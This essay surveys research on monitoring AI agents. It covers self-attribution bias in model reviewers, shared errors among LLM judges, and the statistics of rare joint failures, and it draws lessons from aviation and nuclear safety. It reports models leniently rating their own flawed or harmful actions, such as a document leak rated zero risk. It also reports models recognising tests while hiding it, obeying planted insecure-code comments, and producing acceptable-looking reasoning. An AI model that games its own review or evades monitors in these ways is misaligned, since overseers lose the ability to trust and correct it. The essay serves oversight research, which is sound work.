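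A model may approve its own bad work because it does not know that the work is bad, in which case it would approve the same work from anyone. Or it may judge the work more leniently because the work is its own. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author.

The usual starting point is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), which showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written and linked this ability to a preference for such text. *Self-Attribution Bias*, by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), summarises this and later work. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher marks to text they find predictable, as they do their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour text from other models in the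 same family.

A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so such a preference isn't always a bias. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by having models rate the same piece of work in different settings. They tested ten Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.

In one experiment, a model wrote a fix for a bug in a real software project and rated how likely the fix was to be correct, from 0 to 10. In the baseline setting, the model rated the fix in a new conversation, where it appeared as if a user had submitted it. In the other settings, the model rated the fix either in the same response as the fix itself or in answer to a follow-up question. The researchers ran the project's own tests to see which fixes worked.

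Given one working and one failing repair picked at random, the model rated the working one higher about 99% of the time in a new conversation. This fell to 92% with a follow-up question and 89% within the same response, so the model put the pair in the wrong order about ten times as often. GPT-5's ratings rose mainly for its failing repairs, so the leniency caused it to miss more of them.

In another experiment, researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, and kept only the cases in which it obeyed. They then asked the model whether the result should be approved. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the model was reviewing its own work in the same conversation. The largest swings in ratings came in a simulated office, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation,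 but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not consistently improve the results.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the work made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other, whichever author the instructions named. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own turns of the conversation, and it was usually much weaker if another model had written the work. A developer who tests a monitor on saved examples from other sources may therefore see excellent results, but worse ones when the monitor judges what it has just done.

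The fall in performance is better established than the initial 99%. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers, who also judged code in isolation, did little better than guessing, though they had limited information. Khullar and colleagues used a well-known public set of bugs, and the models may have seen some of the solutions in training. The researchers also caution that their tasks were simple, so the size of the bias in a long working session is unknown.

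A developer can easily avoid this form of partiality by copying the work into a new conversation and asking for a rating there, though this takes some extra computation because the model has to process the material again. But a new conversation doesn't add to the model's knowledge. If a coding agent writes a faulty program because it assumes the circle through three points is always the smallest one around them, even an impartial copy of the agent will approve the program.

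It is harder to tell partiality from ignorance in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This could be favouritism, but the models also had trouble picking out the key findings in research tasks. A model that missed a finding in its own report may not give a human report credit for including it. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges tend to favour models like themselves has the same two possible explanations.

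### When the reviewer depends on the author

A reviewer who doesn't favor the author can still depend on the author for information. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI of weaknesses in how AI companies supervise their coding agents. When an agent submits code for human review, it attaches its own account of what it did and why. The researchers argue that reviewers, even sharp ones, tend to accept the stated intention and interpret the code accordingly.

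Suppose an agent writes that it has removed an unused security check. A reviewer who starts from this sentence may look at whether the agent removed the check cleanly, while one who starts from the code is more likely to ask whether anything still uses it. If the agent was wrong about that, its false belief caused the error and also steered the first reviewer away from it, making the belief a common cause of both failures. The F-15 pilots over Iraq were in a similar position when they looked for hostile helicopters after a briefing that left out the friendly ones.

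A monitor needs to know what the user requested in order to judge an agent's work. Without any context, a monitor that saw a deleted file couldn't tell whether the user had asked the agent to delete it, and would have to choose between many false alarms and many misses. The agent's report is a different kind of evidence, because it contains claims that the review is supposed to test.

Tests can contain their author's mistakes too. An agent that makes the circle mistake will write a program that sometimes reports that points don't fit when they do. If the same agent writes the test, it may record "does not fit" as the expected answer, and the faulty program will pass. If someone later corrects the program, the test will fail, and the correction will look like the error.

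The Oxford and SaferAI researchers expect this problem to grow. As agents add code, tests and documentation to a company's software, later agents learn conventions from that material, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal. An agent's consistent blind spots can become part of the standard for judging its work.

Their analysis also covers problems of timing. A new model behaves differently from its first day, but the monitor keeps applying rules meant for the old one until somebody updates them. The monitor's score may also arrive after colleagues have merged the code, so the warning often comes too late to stop the merge. Companies may also drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything. This saves effort if a rule is useless, but a useful rule against a rare and serious event may never have flagged anything either.

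The researchers used three methods of hazard analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to study an imaginary developer, which they based on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These methods are good at finding ways a system could fail even when each part works properly. They can't measure how often reviewers at a real company defer to an agent's explanation, and the companies may have safeguards they have not made public.

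### How monitoring may get harder

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profits. They concluded that current oversight depends on features of AI models that could easily disappear, and identified more than twenty ways it might get worse. They consider each one uncertain but expect some decline unless developers act to prevent it.

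Written reasoning is the most important of these features. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps gives the monitor less to read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the account may be inaccurate, as Anthropic found in April 2025.

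Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to produce it while continuing to behave badly. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear evidence that this made the models harder to monitor, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading of this kind would make models harder to monitor, and it still aims to avoid it.

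The experts also worried that models recognise tests and behave better in them. Taylor and colleagues write that this already threatens the validity of some audits. For the same reason, a monitor's miss rate on staged misbehaviour may not apply to what agents do when they believe the work is real. Another concern is that future models may store memories as numbers instead of text, or keep learning between sessions, so a monitor would have to follow changes that nobody can read.

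If models write down less of their thinking, a monitor can try to read it directly from their internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn that activity into ordinary text using two models. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

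Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the transcript would have missed these cases. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful or understandable descriptions. Both translating models start as copies of the model they interpret, so they may share some of its errors.

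Anthropic now bases production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still supplement a monitor that reads transcripts, because they use evidence the agent didn't choose to write down. Taylor and colleagues reach a similar view of methods that examine a model's internals. Developers have begun to use the simplest of these methods in some products, but the more advanced ones are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

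Developers could also train models to report their own misconduct. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, this training could become a central part of oversight as written reasoning becomes less useful. They disagreed about whether models would keep reporting honestly outside training, since a model might learn to report misconduct only when there are signs that someone will check.

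## Can a shared mistake be found when both systems agree?

When a checker makes the same mistake as the system it checks, there is no disagreement to give anyone a reason to investigate. Ordinary monitoring therefore misses the most serious failures.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured how many shared errors agreement can hide. Four language models read extracts from 15,600 annual reports by American companies and flagged loan terms that set a numerical limit on the borrower's finances, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four gave the same answer for about 89% of the reports, so a team that reviewed only disagreements would have accepted those answers without checking them. Gun then had two more advanced models read a sample of the reports in full, and settled their disagreements by hand. About 5% of the reports in which all four models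 had found no limit contained one. All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that had one.

Gun also changed a rule used by all four models so that limits in documents attached to a report would count too. Each model then flagged 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more of the reports, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so tracking disagreement alone would have missed nearly all of the increase. All four answers switched from no to yes for 310 reports, and 98 of the 100 that Gun had checked did contain a limit.

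### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them. Suppose three judges rate an answer 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The answer may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 5 and have some feature that made all three overrate it by about 3 points. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation from them can tell which is true. The proof generalises this example by showing that if you add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same.

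Disagreement can even point the wrong way. Let each judge's error be the sum of a shared part, with variance C, and an individual part, with variance U. For a panel of J judges:

- variance of the panel's average error = C + U/J
- expected disagreement (the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean) = U × (J − 1)/J

In two hypothetical panels of five judges, all the judges are equally accurate. Each has an error variance of 5, made up of a shared part, C, and an independent part, U. In the first panel, C is 4 and U is 1, so disagreement is only 0.8, but the variance of the average error is 4.2. In the second, C is 0 and U is 5, so disagreement is 4, but the variance of the average error is only 1.

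The same problem affects statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement. Gun applied a standard method of this kind to the four models' answers and estimated that a unanimous "no" had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Reading the reports gave a figure of about 1 in 20.

Shared errors do more damage when a system writes many answers and submits the one the judges score highest, because the winner may be the answer that benefits most from an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much the judges will overrate the winner on average. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 2 answers to 32 multiplies it by about 2.2. Adding judges reduces the part of the limit that comes from individual errors, but not the part that comes from shared errors.

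Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a known correct answer or a person's judgement. If that evidence is unreliable, its errors will look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel, because every judge's score is compared with the same wrong value. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside sources can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated, but two similar language models would be a poor choice. They also devised a guarantee based on this method, but when they tried it on 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

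### What a contradiction proves

Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to a model separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of such cases the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

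Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims. On 10 pairs, both accept the false claim, and on 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. On the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do, their answers are consistent and look the same as those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can establish a higher minimum than the floor from the verdicts alone without making assumptions about which claims are true.

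The study tested 15 models that anyone can download, from five families. The largest had more than 200 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the smallest. The claims came from five datasets that covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive. There were 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Four of the datasets could supply opposite claims.

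The floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to answer yes to almost anything and so often gave contradictory answers. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by changing how confident a model had to be before its answer counted as a yes. The floor then accounted for 30% to 78%.

Even with this correction, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on the three harder datasets with opposite claims. The floor was only enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

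A high floor therefore proves that there is a problem, but a low floor doesn't rule one out. If developers train a model to answer opposite questions consistently, the floor can fall almost to zero while the model remains just as wrong. The method also requires exact opposites. "Some tests passed" and "some tests failed" can both be true, so two models that accept both statements may both be right.

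### Internal activity and different model families

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to judge the claims from the numbers inside the models. They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to separate true claims from false ones. The table compares probes with the models' own answers when both accept the same share of claims. The middle rows use the joint-failure formula to divide false agreement into two parts.

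| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Average error correlation (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy. Each probe was wrong less often than the model's own answers, but the probes' mistakes were at least as correlated. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models were not.

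The probes' shared errors were also harder to prove. On the questions about a passage, the floor accounted for only 5% of the probes' false agreement. In 73% of that agreement, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues trained these probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers whether or not they are right.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for at most about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has little effect on the total.

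The comparison was slightly unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other.

Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who built the models. Looking only for low correlation can also lead to a worse pair. Because its models were weaker, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9% on the simple facts, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

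### Which agreed answers deserve a second look?

The consistency floor doesn't identify the shared errors that remain hidden. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector to rank the claims that both probes had accepted, from most to least suspicious. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

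The detector scored 0.82 on claims from the dataset it had trained on, but about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen. On the simple facts, a reviewer who read the 10% of agreed claims that the detector rated most suspicious would have found 78% of the false ones if the detector had trained on similar claims, and 38% if it had trained on the other datasets. A detector moved to a new dataset did worse than guessing in about one in six combinations.

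A detector that used only the better model's activity did as well as one that used both models'. An ordinary truth probe of the more accurate type did better, scoring 0.90. Even ranking claims by how narrowly the less certain probe had accepted them scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. Reviewers who could read only a tenth of the agreed claims would find more than twice as many false ones by following this ranking as by choosing at random.

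These results are consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because the probes were trained on claims that people had labelled true or false, which gave them outside information that the judges' scores lack.

However, any ranking based on confidence will do badly when models are confidently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 GPT-4.1 answers to each of many graduate-level science questions. Even when at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the rate may be lower for newer ones.

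Different models can also share a confident error. On 6 of 198 science questions in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), every model on a panel gave the same answer and was marked wrong. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models followed. On one chemistry question, for example, they all gave an energy per mole because that is the usual way to report it.

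### Reading a sample of the agreed cases

Gun recommends that somebody read a random sample of the cases on which all the models agree. In Gun's own sample of 220 unanimous "no" answers, 16 were wrong, and all 16 had a cause that the four models shared:

- In five reports, the relevant passage was not in the extracts the models received.
- In eight, the instructions did not ask for that kind of limit.
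- In two, the limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break. The models left the page number out of their quotations, so the software could not match the quotations to the text and rejected them.

Another model that used the same extracts, instructions and software would probably have missed all 16. The readers found them because they had the full reports and a more direct question. Twelve of the 16 count as misses only under Gun's broad definition of a limit. The error rate among unanimous "no" answers falls from about 5% to about 1% when the definition covers only plain tests that a borrower must keep meeting.

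The readers were language models too, so they may have missed some of the same limits. Gun labelled 40 of the clauses without seeing the readers' verdicts. Of the 30 with a settled answer, Gun's labels matched 24, contradicted two and left four undecided. This gives some reassurance about the clauses the readers found, but the check could not detect any that both readers missed.

Reading a random sample of the agreed cases works well when 5% of them are wrong, but it is inefficient when errors are rare. If one agreed case in 1,000 is wrong, someone who reads 500 has only a 39% chance of finding an error.

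### Planting known errors

A developer can get more information from each case by planting errors and counting how many both systems miss. Suppose a tester plants 200 errors in a set of programs and gives the programs to two reviewers. The first misses 40 errors, the second misses 60, and 30 of these are missed by both. If the reviewers missed errors independently, both would miss only about 12. The correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.49, and the second reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors that the first misses.

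Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, so different systems can catch some of the errors that others miss. But running the same model three times found no additional errors.

All of the systems missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently at their separate rates, there would be less than a 2% chance that any of the 100 errors would get past them all. In all seven cases, Litvak had removed something from the paper. In one, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Reviewers may find such gaps harder to notice because the text contains no wrong sentence.

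Litvak did not measure false alarms. The 11 systems made about 3,600 comments in total. Many probably overlapped or pointed to real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find the 93 planted errors.

The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a model inserted contradictions into published AI papers. The researchers' own review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real mistakes, it raised a similar problem in only 26%. The subject matter may explain part of this gap, since the system was designed for machine-learning papers and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics.

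*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.4 did much worse on errors taken from published corrections than on artificial ones.

Even realistic errors can give a misleading result if their mix differs from that of real errors. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of the faulty programs written by models for students' work. But about two-thirds of the models' errors were of two kinds, faulty conditions and mistakes at the limits of a range, while real students' errors were more varied. Testers can also distort the mix when they discard unsuitable errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, one filtering step kept 4% to 28% of the errors one model produced, depending on the type of error.

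Litvak suggests using the systems' catch rates to correct the mix. If reviewers catch only a tenth of some type of error, the true number is about ten times the number they find in real papers. But this fails for the most important errors, the types the systems never catch, because their count in real papers will be zero however many there are.

A tester also can't plant a misconception that the tester shares. Someone prone to the coding agents' circle mistake, for example, would not recognise it as an error. Planted errors can prove that two systems share a weakness, but a good result applies only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

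### How many cases would prove that joint failure is rare?

Suppose a developer wants to show that two systems fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The developer picks n cases at random from real use, has someone establish the right answer to each, and finds no joint failure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

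0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a single joint failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is three divided by the rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 cases for a rate of 1 in 100.

| Joint failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a joint failure | Reading time at five minutes each |
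|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

A pair of systems that meets the target may still not pass the test. If the true rate of joint failure is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the pair has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one. A test that allows one joint failure needs about 47,000 cases.

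Testing each system separately cannot show whether their failures are independent. About 300 cases without a failure would show that each system fails less than once in 100, but multiplying the two rates to get a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000 assumes independence.

A better shortcut is to test the checker only on the first system's errors. If the first system is known to be wrong once in 100 cases, a checker that catches all 299 of the errors it is tested on would meet the target. But those errors have to be typical of everything the first system gets wrong, including mistakes nobody has noticed. Planted errors are much easier to collect, but they meet this condition only if they closely match the real ones.

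These figures assume that the reader who supplies the right answers makes no mistakes. A reader who recognises only half of the joint failures would need about 60,000 clean cases instead of 30,000. If the reader has the same misconception as both systems, no number of cases will be enough. The result also applies only to the versions tested, so a developer who replaces either model can't assume it still holds.

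This kind of testing is impractical for the most demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* cites the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, proving this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

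Testers can reduce the work if they know where failures are likely. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random testing with an analysis of the paths a program can take. The combination is most useful when rare failures are concentrated among certain inputs. Nobody can list a language model's possible paths this way, but a developer could still test suspected hard cases more heavily and weight the results by how often such cases occur in real use. This would save effort only on the difficulties the developer already suspects, and random sampling would still have to find the rest.

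## What makes a checker fail differently from the system it checks?

Gun's four models missed loan limits that the readers found. The readers were also language models, but they had the full reports. A checker can differ from the system it checks in many ways, but a difference helps only if it affects whatever caused the error.

Engineers have argued for all five kinds of difference in the table, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

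| What differs | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Missing or false input | Measured in Gun's study, where readers with the full reports found what four models had missed |
| Method | Errors that come with one way of solving a problem | Measured with mixed results. Changing the programming language barely reduced identical failures among coding agents |
| Specification | Wrong or ambiguous requirements | Measured in simulated flights |
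| Training data | False beliefs learned from a common source | Measured only indirectly. Pairing models from different families helped little, but their data may overlap |
| Scope (a narrower task) | Mistakes that come from complexity | Mostly argument, with some support from aviation |

Protection systems in nuclear plants often have several channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate, according to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). A faulty pressure gauge then affects only one channel. A developer could similarly give a monitor a separate source of information, such as the computer's own log of changed files, instead of the agent's account of what it changed.

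Training data is much harder to vary on purpose, because a developer who buys two models seldom knows what either company trained them on.

### Flight computers with two channels

On Airbus airliners since the A320, computers read the pilot's controls and move the aircraft's control surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how each computer checks itself. A command channel works out how to move a surface, and a monitoring channel checks the result. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If their results differ significantly, the computer disconnects its outputs and another computer takes over. Disconnecting replaces a wrong command with a missing one, which is much safer as long as a working computer remains.

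The two channels run different software, but their hardware has basically the same design. Airbus therefore also installs two types of computer. The secondary type has a different processor and a separate functional specification that omits some features, such as certain automatic protections. Traverse and colleagues expect the simpler program to be more robust.

Having two types of computer helped on two reported flights. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type, because a batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, a fault in one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both were hardware problems, so they show the value of different hardware but not how well different software catches a programming error.

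Airbus also found that working separately did not guarantee different designs. As the number of component suppliers fell, two teams that chose their parts independently became more likely to choose the same ones. The teams now agree in advance to use different parts. A developer who picks models from two companies has a similar problem if both companies started from the same base model. The developer would have to ask whether they did.

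### A separately written specification

Two channels built to the same requirements will not catch a mistake in those requirements. Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024) write in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* that aircraft makers usually use one set of requirements for both channels, and that nearly all serious incidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. They used a simulated regional jet to test a monitor that had its own requirements.

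The monitor combined 24 simple checks. Some tested for dangerous states, such as too steep a bank. Others compared the aircraft's movement with the pilot's control inputs. One of these raised an alarm if the pilot pushed the controls more than halfway to one side and the aircraft rolled at less than 3.4 degrees per second. Three checks compared the main control program's commands with those of a simpler backup program.

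In 857 tests, the researchers introduced 26 kinds of dangerous failure. The monitor caught 17 kinds every time. Its lowest detection rate was 37.5%, for cases where a protective function switched on by mistake and stopped the aircraft from responding to the pilot's attempts to raise or lower the nose. An aircraft in steady flight does not exceed any limit when this happens, so most of the checks had nothing to detect.

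Only one check caught any of those cases, and it also raised false alarms in 15.5% of the tests of normal flight. Hübener and colleagues recommend dropping it, but their simplified monitor would then miss this failure completely unless they improve another check. Seven checks never raised a false alarm, but three of them contributed little to detection. Some checks raised false alarms in more than 20% of the tests with severe gusts.

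The researchers had no real requirement errors to test, so they simulated the worst effects such errors might have. Real errors may be subtler, but the results show that a monitor with separate requirements can catch many failures that two channels with the same requirements would both accept.

### A simple checker for a complex system

The flight monitor was also much simpler than the program it watched. henryaj gives the example of an automatic defibrillator, which does not need a cardiologist's knowledge because it watches for one signal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes a similar monitor for a vehicle's machine-learning sensor, so that the vehicle depends less on the sensor always being right. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also recommends such monitors, but notes that extra components can add complexity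 and give attackers more to exploit.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so large a program had no faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once per 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system does less and does not depend on software. It is simple enough that its designers might credibly claim it has no design faults.

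Littlewood and Rushby based a theory on this difference. They call a system *perfect* if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it ran, and *possibly perfect* if there is a credible case that this is so. Let p_A be the rate at which the complex system fails and p_B the probability that the simple one is not perfect. Then:

joint failure rate ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one is imperfect, the two fail together on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

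This looks like the multiplication that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited, but it is legitimate for the following reasons:

1. A perfect system never fails, so the two can fail together only if the simple system is imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect system, which is that it fails every time the complex one does. Joint failure then requires only that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
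3. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. The complex system's failure may be a sign that today's demand is hard, but a hard demand cannot put a fault into a design that has none. The two probabilities are therefore independent, and it is correct to multiply them.

The multiplication in the last step does not work for two failure rates. Suppose the simple system is known to fail on 1 in 100 demands. Multiplying this by the complex system's rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000, but the same demands may be hard for both systems. If the simple system's failures include all of the complex one's, both fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. To calculate the joint rate, a developer would need the covariance between the demands' difficulty for one system and their difficulty for the other, which is rarely available.

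The 1 in 100 is a judgement about a design, so the resulting figure of 1 in 100,000 is also partly a judgement. It is an average over two possibilities. The systems never fail together if the simple one is perfect, but they may fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands if it is not. An assessor who has misjudged the simple system could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

### What nuclear assessors will accept

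An assessor may also have doubts that affect both systems. If the complex system fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether its designers misunderstood the requirements, and so whether the simple system's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both:

joint failure rate ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is 1 in 100,000, the bound in the example rises from 1 to about 2 in 100,000.

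They took this value from British practice. They report that, for civil nuclear systems, the recommended lower limit on any claimed probability of common-cause failure was 1 in 100,000. Assessors in other British industries commonly applied similar limits to whole systems. The reasoning is that some doubt about requirements and shared hazards always remains, however good the evidence about the separate parts.

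With such a limit, improving the two systems soon stops helping. If p_A and p_B both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. A developer who adds a second AI checker and simply multiplies the error rates leaves this limit out of the calculation.

Littlewood and Rushby also cite a later method that does not assume that beliefs about the two systems are independent. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the joint rate is below 1 in 100 million, because the 5% and 10% doubts add up to 15%, which is more than the doubt about either system alone.

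### Watching for the right thing

A monitor that works perfectly can still miss a failure if the rule it applies is inadequate. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to move fuel between the tanks. The one in charge gave the right commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps.

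A separate device measured the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and the system still classed one of them as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had better data. A wrong judgement about the fuel computers' health therefore also blocked the independent warning.

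They argue that a better monitor would have watched how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. It could have raised the alarm earlier in the flight, probably without many false alarms. This check comes from asking what would make the aircraft unsafe, not from the list of tasks given to the fuel computers.

A monitor can also do harm by following a bad rule correctly. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. By contrast, a low-fuel warning would only have made the A340's crew check the tanks, so the warning's designers could have tolerated many more false alarms.

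### Could a language model be possibly perfect?

A checker that fails even once in testing is not perfect. Anthropic's early classifier for Claude Code missed some dangerous actions, so its p_B is 1, and the formula guarantees only that the pair fails no more often than the coding agent alone. The classifier does much better than that in practice, but Anthropic has to measure it to find out how much better.

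Even a model that passed every test would lack the other evidence that Littlewood and Rushby look for, such as a precise specification and a proof that the program meets it. Developers can describe misbehaviour in words but not as an exact rule that covers every case. A large language model is also far from simple.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the theory to a "quasi-perfect" system, which might fail but only extremely rarely. A language model might one day meet this weaker standard on a narrow task. But showing that a failure rate is below even 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and the result would not hold against someone deliberately searching for cases that fail.

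Small conventional programs are better candidates. A few lines of code could block every command that deletes files outside a project's folder, and a programmer might be able to prove that they always work. Littlewood and Rushby note that some tools can generate a provably correct monitor from a precisely stated rule. Such a program would not detect an agent quietly sabotaging an experiment, because nobody can precisely state a rule against sabotage. For much of what developers worry about, they can therefore realistically choose only between imperfect checkers.

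### Proof checkers

Mathematics is the main exception. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its *kernel*, a relatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An AI model may find a proof by guesswork or confused reasoning, but this does not affect whether the kernel accepts it. Another language model might accept an invalid step because it looks plausible, whereas the kernel checks only whether the step follows from the rules.

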